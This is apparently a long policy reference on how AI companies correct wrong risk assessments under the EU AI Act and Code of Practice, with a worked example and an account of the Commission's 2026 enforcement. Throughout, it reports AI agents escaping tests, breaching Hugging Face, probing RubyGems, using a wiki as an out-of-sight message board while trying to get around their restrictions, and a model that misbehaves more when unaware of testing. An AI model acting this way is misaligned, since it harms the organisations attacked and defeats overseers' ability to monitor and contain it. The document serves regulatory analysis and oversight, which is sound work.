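A share of 33.5% corresponds to odds of about 0.50, and 56.1% to odds of about 1.28. If d₁/d₀ became about two and a half times as large between the two periods, the observed share would rise this much with no change among the attackers. That would be a big improvement for six months, so detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But it could explain a substantial part, because Anthropic was expanding its monitoring for this kind of activity and the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

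Guru and colleagues also found more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, which supports their view that misuse is becoming more serious. Their sample gives weaker support to their claim that the number of such attackers is growing, because they chose the accounts for their detail. The risk scores also do not measure successful attacks, so an account can score highly for building a working tool that nobody ever used.

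### What each kind of evidence can establish

The extra harm from misuse depends on how many people try and how many of them succeed. Let A₀ and A₁ be the number of attempts without and with the model, and s₀ and s₁ the corresponding success rates. The number of additional successful attacks is

A₁s₁ − A₀s₀.

A trial estimates success rates for the people and tasks it includes. It does not measure how many attempts people will make, and AI could increase that number by making a difficult project look feasible. Records of misuse show some of the attempts made with AI, but not what would have happened without it.

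| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Whether access to a model changes success for a particular group | How many people will attempt misuse, and how experts or newer models would do | Artificial conditions, too few successes, models that are soon out of date |
| Misuse report | That a particular kind of misuse has happened | How common it is, and how much the model added | Companies see only their own service, miss hidden misuse and choose striking cases |
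| Incident count | How detected misuse changes over time | The total number of attempts, and how many caused harm | Changes in detection, definitions and the choice of accounts |

The evidence needed to overturn an assessment depends on what the company claimed. A single confirmed intrusion refutes the claim that a model's safeguards prevent all serious attacks, but not the claim that such attacks are rare. The laboratory trial weakens the inference that a model with high test scores can make beginners dangerous. It doesn't refute Anthropic's position in May 2025, which was only that it could not rule out a serious danger. That position still looks reasonable, since the trial's results came nine months later and did not rule out a large effect. If better trials show that companies overstated the risk, whether those companies must update their assessments is a separate legal question.

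The absence of AI-enabled biological attacks is not very reassuring either. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are very rare anyway. Suppose one normally occurs every ten years on average, and someone thinks AI is equally likely to have doubled this rate or left it unchanged. A year without an attack lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 47.5%. Cyberattacks are far more frequent, so a doubling would show up much sooner if anyone could count them reliably.

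Safeguards can also distort the count. In one of the biology cases, a platform that resold access to Claude took the requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic would have seen fewer dangerous requests, even though the platform's customers had not changed their research. Companies would have to share such findings to tell whether a safeguard had stopped misuse or moved it elsewhere.

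A company can at least measure how much misuse it misses on its own service by having testers pose as attackers without telling the staff who monitor for it. If the monitors caught 40 of 100 testers and also caught 400 real attackers, the company could estimate that there were about 1,000 real attackers in total. The true number would probably be higher, since real attackers have more reason to hide, but the estimate would be far more useful than a count with no detection rate.

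## The European rule on reopening a risk assessment

A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must reopen a model's risk assessment when it has good reason to think its case for releasing the model no longer holds. This duty comes from Measure 7.6 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, which Samwald and colleagues drafted. The measure covers tests that turn out to predict real use poorly, but sets no fixed deadline for finishing the new assessment.

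### The law behind the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. It contains no procedure for correcting an assessment. Samwald and colleagues base their correction procedure on the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law), under which providers should keep assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life.

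Following the voluntary Code in full does not conclusively prove that a provider has complied with the Act. In principle, the AI Office could decide that a company had followed Measure 7.6 and still broken Article 55. This seems unlikely, because the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a temporary measure until the EU adopts harmonised standards for these models.

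The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendments give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems but do not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Code has not changed either, and the Commission's page still offers the July 2025 version.

It is unclear when the Code will next change. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office encourages reviews of such codes "as appropriate". In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters had recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases.

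### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Mistral AI and the four large developers named at the start of this reference. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, is on the list.

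The safety chapter probably doesn't affect most of the 21. It applies only to models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have such a model.

Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55, but they have to show compliance another way. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission judges these alternatives. A company like Meta therefore doesn't have to follow Measure 7.6 step by step, but it would be wise to have a comparable way of noticing and correcting a wrong assessment. By not signing, it also gives up the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025). Bertuzzi adds that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

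The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models released before August 2, 2025. GPT-4o is one of those older models.

### What obliges a provider to reopen an assessment

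Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks "has been materially undermined".

The rule depends on whether the provider's argument still holds, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. A company could be right that a risk is acceptable and still have to reopen the assessment because its evidence no longer supports that conclusion. METR described something close to this in its first review of Anthropic's February report, accepting the conclusion on automated research but finding the evidence for it inadequate. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than proof, so a credible outside result could meet it before the company has reproduced the result.

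Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially. (Affordances are what a model's set-up allows it to do, such as use a browser.) More training, new tools or more computing power per task could each cause such a change.
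3. People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways, or will soon do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. Developments have materially undermined the external validity of the provider's evaluations, materially improved the best available evaluation methods, or given other reasons to think the assessment materially inaccurate.

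These are only examples, so something else could also oblige a provider to act.

#### Conditions written in advance

The first ground depends on Measure 7.2, which requires a provider to describe in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The provider thus specifies before release what would count as evidence against that justification, much as OpenAI's researchers did when they registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4.

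A useful condition is one outsiders can check, such as "an independent team gets the model to solve more than 45 of our 100 hacking tasks". A condition like "evidence emerges that the model is unsafe" adds nothing, because the provider would have to act on such evidence anyway. Conditions can also cover safeguards. If Anthropic had written in February 2026 that its argument about biological risk would fail if any platform with outside users ran without filters, somebody might have checked the contractors' platforms sooner.

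Providers choose these conditions themselves and have an incentive to keep them vague. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects more broadly that AI companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The objection is a good one against the first ground but weaker against the other four, which apply whether or not the provider wrote anything down.

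#### Incidents at other companies

The fourth ground is very broad if read literally, because a "similar model" can belong to a competitor. Every near miss at one company might then force several others to reopen their assessments.

The surrounding text can support either a broad or a narrow reading. Measure 1.3, which covers a provider's general safety framework, mentions incidents and near misses only if they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. Measure 7.6, which covers Model Reports, has no such qualification. The drafters may have wanted a stricter rule for Model Reports, or they may have seen no need to repeat the qualification because the incident must undermine the justification in any case.

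The second reading is more convincing because the Code's recitals call for interpreting it in light of its purpose and keeping the work proportionate to the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code the same way, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. On this reading, a near miss at OpenAI matters to Google if it casts doubt on an argument Google made about its own model.

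#### The fifth ground

The fifth ground matters most for tests that fail to predict real use. Its first part, lost external validity, can apply even if the provider ran every test correctly, because people may later learn more about how the test relates to real use. For example, a forecast may fail, or researchers may find that the model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test. The Code requires external validity, so an evaluation that loses it no longer meets the standard for a full assessment.

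The second part concerns better methods, and it can apply before anyone has found a new danger. Suppose a model passed the best available test for sabotage, and researchers then publish a test that detects twice as many sabotaging models. The old pass is now weaker evidence, regardless of how this model does on the new test.

Read strictly, this could require continual reassessment, because somebody improves a method almost every month. The word "materially" has to limit it, and a reasonable reading is that a new method matters only if it could plausibly change a result the justification depends on. A better biology test, for example, would not be a reason to reopen an argument about cyberattacks.

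The third part covers anything else that suggests the assessment is materially inaccurate. Leaked test answers, a mistake in the data and a safeguard that wasn't running would all count. These rules are easy to leave out of a summary. For example, the Future of Life Institute's overview of the assessment process mentions only two reasons to repeat the assessment, and neither is the fifth ground.

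### What "materially inaccurate" means

Samwald and colleagues do not define "materially inaccurate". Since the assessment includes every step up to the decision to accept a risk, it can be inaccurate because the provider overlooked a risk, misestimated one, or misapplied its own criteria.

It makes more sense to call an error material if the justification, as written, no longer holds after the error is corrected. A new assessment can then establish whether a different justification supports the same decision to release the model. If an error were material only when it would have changed that decision, a company would have to finish a new assessment to find out whether it had to start one.

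Some arithmetic makes this more precise. Suppose that a provider defines its risk tiers by the score on one test. Let s be the model's score, m the safety margin and T the score at which the next, unacceptable tier begins. The provider's argument is that

s + m < T.

New evidence gives a corrected score s′ and perhaps a corrected margin m′. The error is material if s′ + m′ is at least T.

The margin can change because it depends partly on how accurate similar assessments have been. For example, an assessment might have a score of 30, a margin of 15 and a limit of 60. If the true score turns out to be 40, adding the margin gives 55, which is below the limit, so the argument still holds. But a provider that has just been wrong by 10 points may need a wider margin. With a margin of 20, the total reaches the limit of 60 and the argument fails.

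Few real justifications rely on only one score. Anthropic's arguments about misalignment, for instance, combine tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. One can still apply the same approach to them by removing the false premise and checking whether the remaining premises support the conclusion.

### From the new assessment to the updated report

A provider with reasonable grounds must carry out the full assessment again. It can keep parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, so a problem with the cyber tests doesn't require it to repeat sound biology tests. But it must decide again whether the overall risk is acceptable, because the overall risk includes the part that has changed.

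For most risks and methods, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for new tests. The provider must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it can't find any or the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with the safety margin included. If it doesn't, or can foresee that it soon won't, it must make the risks acceptable before proceeding. It restricts access to the model, withdraws it or recalls it, as necessary. It also adds safeguards and then reassesses the risks.

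Since a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, it needs a wider margin before it publishes them.

Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow them to go ahead with more capable models if competitors are already deploying unsafe ones. A company could try to use such a clause to keep selling a model after discovering that it had underestimated the risk. At a meeting with signatories on July 17, 2026, the AI Office said that these clauses could be justified only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

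The provider then updates its Model Report and adds a change log with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the report was updated. Under Measure 7.7, it must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of a "confirmed" update, meaning one that has received the provider's internal approvals. The provider can redact only what national security law requires it to.

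The order is different when the provider itself changes the model. If OpenAI adds a new tool that materially changes what a released model can do, the company must finish the assessment and the report before users get the tool.

The public may never see the correction, because providers must publish summaries of their Model Reports and updates only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. When OpenAI left the Hugging Face breach out of its GPT-5.6 system card, outsiders could not tell from the card whether the company had given the AI Office more information.

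### Reviews on a schedule

Providers must also update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months, and this update also requires a full assessment. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model for every identified risk. The first exemption is a reasonable way to save work, but an assessment can become inaccurate even when the model stays the same.

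OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so a flagship may not stay among a company's most capable models for six months. The routine update may therefore catch few mistakes, and companies will have to make most corrections under the duty to respond to new evidence.

Measure 1.3 covers errors that affect more than one model. A provider must review its framework, the document that sets out its general methods and risk tiers, every 12 months after releasing a model. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The review covers whether the methods suit the provider's models, including those it expects over the next 12 months, and any cases where the provider broke its own rules. When the provider updates the framework, it must explain the changes in a log and give the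 AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. A company that redefines a danger threshold, as Anthropic did in August, would have to explain why.

An error in one model's risk assessment can also affect other models, because a provider can skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The newer model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the parts it skipped. Models released before the Code's publication can serve as references without having gone through the full process, so the safety evidence for some reference models may be weaker than the evidence for the models that depend on them.

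### A worked example

Suppose a company releases a model on November 2, 2026. It writes in its Model Report that the model solved 28 of 100 hacking tasks. The next risk tier begins at 60, and the company adds a margin of 20 points for imperfect elicitation and later improvements. The total of 48 is below 60, so the company finds the risk acceptable. It also writes that this argument would fail if someone got the model to solve more than 45 tasks with publicly available tools.

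| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11 | Outside researchers publish free software that helps the model keep notes and retry failed attacks. With it, the model solves 56 tasks. |
| January 13 | The company's security team reads the results. |
| January 20 | The company repeats the experiment and gets about the same score. |
| January 21 to February 17 | The company tests the model for 20 business days with the new software and longer runs. It now solves 63 tasks. |
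| February 26 | The company's board approves the updated Model Report. |
| March 5 | Last day to give the AI Office access to it. |
| July 20 | Last day to find a new reference, or complete the missing assessments, for smaller models that relied on this one. |

On January 11 the model is still below the limit of 60, but the company's argument has failed because 56 + 20 = 76. The result meets the first ground, because the company itself named this condition, and the fifth, because better elicitation showed that the old score was far too low. It arguably also meets the second, because the new software changes what the model can do in practice.

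The company may have used the best elicitation available in November and done nothing wrong. The duty to update depends on whether the assessment is still sound, regardless of whether anyone was careless.

The company probably becomes aware of the grounds on January 13, though it could argue for January 20, when it confirmed the result. The difference is small here, but it would matter if the company took three months to repeat an experiment that anyone could run with free software.

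The company shouldn't wait until February 26 to protect the public. By January 20 it can foresee that it will find the risk unacceptable, and Measure 4.2 applies from that point. It might block long hacking sessions for users whose identity it hasn't checked. Once the score reaches 63, it needs the safeguards that its framework prescribes for the higher tier. If those aren't enough, it has to withdraw the model. It also has to reconsider its 20-point margin, because the actual error was 35 points.

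Suppose the company had instead argued that its filters stop attackers however capable the model is. That argument would still hold after the score doubled, provided that the filters also work against attacks run through the new software. The company would need to test that before relying on it.

Other providers should read the researchers' paper too. If the software doubles one model's score, it may also double a competitor's, and the competitor may then have reasonable grounds to reopen its own risk assessment.

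### Which grounds the earlier cases would meet

Some of the earlier cases predate the Code, and others concern documents that are not Model Reports. If Measure 7.6 had applied to all of them, they would probably have met these grounds:

- The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a deliberate change in the model's propensities, so it would meet the second ground if it materially affected a systemic risk.
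- OpenAI's mistaken forecast of emotional reliance for GPT-5.4 would meet the fifth ground only if the company had used it to justify accepting a systemic risk.
- The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when it was less aware of being tested would meet the fifth ground, because it weakens the external validity of the alignment tests.
- The discovery that Anthropic's biological filters had been off on its contractors' platforms would meet the fifth ground, because the company had assessed the risk without considering those platforms.
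- The breach of Hugging Face would meet the fourth ground for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in it, while the unreleased model that did most of the damage had no Model Report to update.
- The attacks that Anthropic found in its old test records would meet the fourth ground for the released models involved.
- The espionage campaign of 2025 would meet the fourth ground, and also the third if Anthropic had not expected anyone to use Claude Code in that way.
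- The laboratory trial with beginners would probably meet none of the grounds, because it suggested that written tests had overstated the risk.

### How long is a "reasonable" time?

Providers should complete an update within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. Samwald and colleagues don't define this period, even though completing the update is the step that takes longest. They do set deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents and for sending the AI Office a finished update.

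Some flexibility is reasonable, since a company may need only days to diagnose a disabled filter but months to build a new test of deception. The rest of the chapter suggests rough limits. If proper testing takes 20 business days, a company that needs new tests can hardly finish in under a month. It would also struggle to defend taking more than six months over a known problem when it has to produce a routine update in that time.

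But six months is long enough that users may have moved on to the next model before the AI Office learns what was wrong with the last one. The duty to restrict an unsafe model reduces this danger because it doesn't depend on finishing the report, but it works only if the company recognises early that the risk may be unacceptable.

A company can also delay the five-day deadline by postponing its own approval of the update. The AI Office has some protection against this because providers must record their key risk assessment decisions and provide those records on request. The records should show when a company first knew about a problem and what it did in the meantime.

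### Does the duty discourage companies from looking?

Under Measure 7.6 alone, a company would often save money by not looking for errors, because if it finds one, it has to pay for a new assessment and may have to restrict a profitable model. It avoids these costs unless somebody else finds the error. The Code's recitals include an assurance that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but there is no such assurance for correcting a Model Report.

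Measure 3.5 addresses this problem by requiring post-market monitoring, partly so that providers find out whether a Model Report needs an update. If they run products built on their own model, they must also monitor it in those products. They must consider other methods too, such as paying people who find faults. A provider that doesn't monitor its model may therefore breach this duty even if monitoring would have shown no reason to update the report.

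Providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Once outsiders have found a problem, it is hard for a company to say that it was unaware.

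The monitoring duty has gaps. A provider chooses its own monitoring methods and sets the criteria for selecting evaluators. It also doesn't have to give them this access to a model it considers similarly safe or safer. GovAI finds limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new biological findings before and after deployment. The AI Office explained to signatories in July how analysing real use can support monitoring, and its first formal information requests in August covered the subject, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

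The wording of the trigger may also help. A provider must act if it "has" reasonable grounds, and it arguably has them once the evidence is in its files, even if nobody has read it. Anthropic held transcripts of its models' attacks on real companies for months before anyone looked for them. If the AI Office accepts this argument, companies will have a strong reason to search their records. The provider could reply that its time to complete an update starts only when it becomes aware of the grounds. Both points can be true, but a company that ignored its records for a year would still have to explain how that counted as appropriate monitoring.

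### When the risk was overstated

A provider that overstated a risk doesn't seem to have a duty to correct its assessment. If the company judged a model acceptable and then learns that it is safer than it thought, the justification is stronger than before. The assessment could be called "materially inaccurate", but inaccuracy is only an example of how a justification may be undermined, and learning that a risk is lower doesn't undermine the case for accepting it.

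This asymmetry is sensible because an understated risk can hurt people who had no part in the decision. Companies already have reasons to correct an overstated risk, since safeguards cost money and annoy customers. If a company wants to remove a safeguard that its justification relied on, the justification no longer holds as written, and the company has to make a new case that includes the evidence that the risk was overstated.

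Evidence that a test exaggerates danger can still trigger the duty. A low score on a written biology test remains reassuring if the test always overstates what people can do in a laboratory. But if the test turns out to be unrelated to laboratory success, a low score means little, and a company that relied on one has lost part of its justification.

However, this asymmetry can leave excessive safeguards in place, which can keep legitimate scientists from getting useful help, and the AI Office may spend its limited time on the wrong risks. It also makes past assessments harder to learn from. Suppose that out of 20 assessments, four were too optimistic and four too pessimistic. If providers correct only the first four, the record will show errors in only one direction, and providers who use it to set their safety margins will make them too wide. The AI Office could reduce this bias by asking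 providers to include errors in both directions in their routine six-monthly updates.

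## How the European Commission responded to the incidents of 2026

On August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the European Commission gained the power to enforce companies' duty to correct wrong risk assessments. By early December the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but it had not opened formal proceedings or found that either company had broken the AI Act.

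### What the Commission can now do

The Commission acts through the AI Office. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models come from four articles of the Act:

- Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information.
- Article 92 allows it to test a model itself.
- Article 93 allows it to require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 allows it to impose fines.

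The AI Office can test a model if the provider's information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, formally warns of a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can appoint panel members to run the test and can request access to the source code.

The power to demand information may be more useful for checking external validity than the power to test. A model may recognise a test by the AI Office as a test, but records of real use would show what it does when nobody is testing it.

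According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if the talks don't resolve its concerns. Before August, it could do little more than hold such talks. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out that the Commission can now fine a company for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

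The AI Office has also launched a secure tool for whistleblowers, announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The tool could be especially useful for exposing inaccurate risk assessments, because a company's staff may know that its safety argument has failed long before outsiders do.

### The maximum fine

The Act's maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover applies to practices it prohibits altogether, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. Some news reports nonetheless suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic could face fines of up to 7%. A Reuters story in The Indian Express about the two companies' hacking incidents, for example, gives a range that ends at that maximum.

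For providers of general-purpose models, the limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover, then

maximum fine = max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for any larger company. The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €40 billion up to €1.2 billion. Wrongly applying the 7% figure would give a maximum of €2.8 billion.

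### Reporting a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
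| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. In it, the provider describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and its own response, as far as it knows them. It sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In the final report, the provider must analyze the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

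OpenAI found evidence on July 19–20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so under the five-day rule its first report was due July 25 at the latest. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by July 24, which gave it until July 29. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, which OpenAI did on July 21 and Anthropic on July 30. The Commission has not said when it received their formal reports, so outsiders can't tell whether either company met its deadline.

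Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but the five-day reporting period could not begin until someone at the company knew about them. Like the duty to correct an assessment, this rule can reward a company for not reading its own records. The Code limits this advantage by also requiring providers to set up processes for tracking relevant information before anything goes wrong. A company that discovers an attack three months late may have broken that requirement even if it met the reporting deadline.

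### How this differs from correcting an assessment

A provider may have to report an incident without having to correct its risk assessment. Suppose a company estimated that criminals would use its model in a serious cyberattack about once a year, and it had good reasons for accepting that risk. If one such attack happens in the first year, the company must report it within five days, but the attack is consistent with its estimate, which implied about a 63% chance of at least one in a year. If three independent attacks happened in the first month, the company would have strong grounds to believe its estimate was wrong, because the estimate implied only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of three or more in that time.

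A provider may also have to correct a risk assessment when there is no incident to report. When Anthropic discovered that its biological filters had been off on its contractors' platforms, it knew of no resulting harm, but its argument for accepting the risk had relied on those filters.

Near misses can also cast doubt on a risk assessment without requiring their own report. The Code requires providers to include patterns of near misses in a report only if they seem connected to a serious incident. The AI Office may therefore not learn of a near miss unless the provider updates its Model Report or a serious incident follows.

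In practice, the duty to report an incident often leads to the duty to correct the risk assessment. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes incident reports as a way to find out where earlier evaluations fell short. A company that explains in its final report why its safeguards failed will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to reopen an assessment that relied on them. But the first report is due within days, while the Code allows a "reasonable" time to correct the assessment.

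### The first requests for information

Commission officials confirmed on July 31 that they were in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said they might follow up more formally. On August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

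In these requests, the AI Office asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, a range too broad for an investigation of the summer's attacks. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

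### The German wiki and RubyGems

Two more incidents involving OpenAI came to light in September, and in both cases outside researchers published the details.

The first incident concerned DseWiki, a German wiki written by software developers. Four researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used it as a message board between May 11 and July 2. The agents stored results there, answered one another's questions and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

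It is unclear whether OpenAI reported this incident to the Commission. According to ABC Color, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, when asked about the wiki, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, states that OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI may have filed the report only after the researchers went public, in which case Euractiv was repeating older information. Regnier could also have meant the report on Hugging Face. The date the report arrived would have helped to settle this, but Regnier declined to give it.

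The second incident concerned RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download software. Independent researchers reported on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

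Euractiv and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) both present this as a failure to follow the EU's rules. Whether it was one depends on what the agents did. If OpenAI's account is right, there was no serious harm to report. If the agents tried to exploit the flaw and failed, this was probably a near miss, which could still require OpenAI to reopen an assessment. The duty to report would clearly apply only if the agents broke in and did serious damage.

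Euractiv says the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may interpret the duty narrowly. The evidence for a narrow interpretation is weaker if OpenAI did report the wiki incident, which seems less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. A company that reports only proven damage deprives the AI Office of early warnings. OpenAI's staff noticed agents gaining unauthorised internet access in May, before the breach of Hugging Face in July.

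### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

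Some of the October coverage may refer to the August requests. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, spoke about requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as in August. However, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter saying that the Commission contacted both companies in October specifically about the breaches.

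The Commission sent more questions on Friday, November 6. Virkkunen explained in Lisbon that the Commission had received reports of individual incidents but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This seriously limits any system that depends on companies reporting their own incidents.

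The November questions came closest to addressing inaccurate assessments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on November 24, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, published by the French technology site KultureGeek. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. That was still its position on December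 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Has anyone revised a Model Report?

By then, neither the Commission nor the two companies had announced that the Commission had demanded a Model Report or that either company had revised one because of the incidents. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because Model Reports are largely confidential. Both companies have signed the Code, so they must give the AI Office any updated report without waiting for a request.

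The November questions are inconclusive evidence that the updates had not arrived. The Commission would hardly need to ask how an assessment had changed if it had the new version and its change log, but the questions also covered security practices and may have covered models used only inside the companies. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no Model Report, so even a perfect update to the report on GPT-5.6 Sol would have left much unanswered.

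Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that information requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results, because the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can respond to a threatened restriction by saying it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has dealt with a safety problem. Cutting off access would suit the incidents of 2026 better than a recall, because the attacks came from the companies' own tests, not from customers.

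### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Any formal case may depend on whether the Act applies to tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but experts still doubt that the Act covers these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The Commission has given two slightly different answers about when the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with its "large pre-training run".

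Under the official's narrower view, the duties begin only when a model gets out, so the company would have had no duty under the Act to contain it before the escape. The Commission could ask for an incident report afterwards, but it would struggle to punish poor containment. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but this would be possible only under the broader view.

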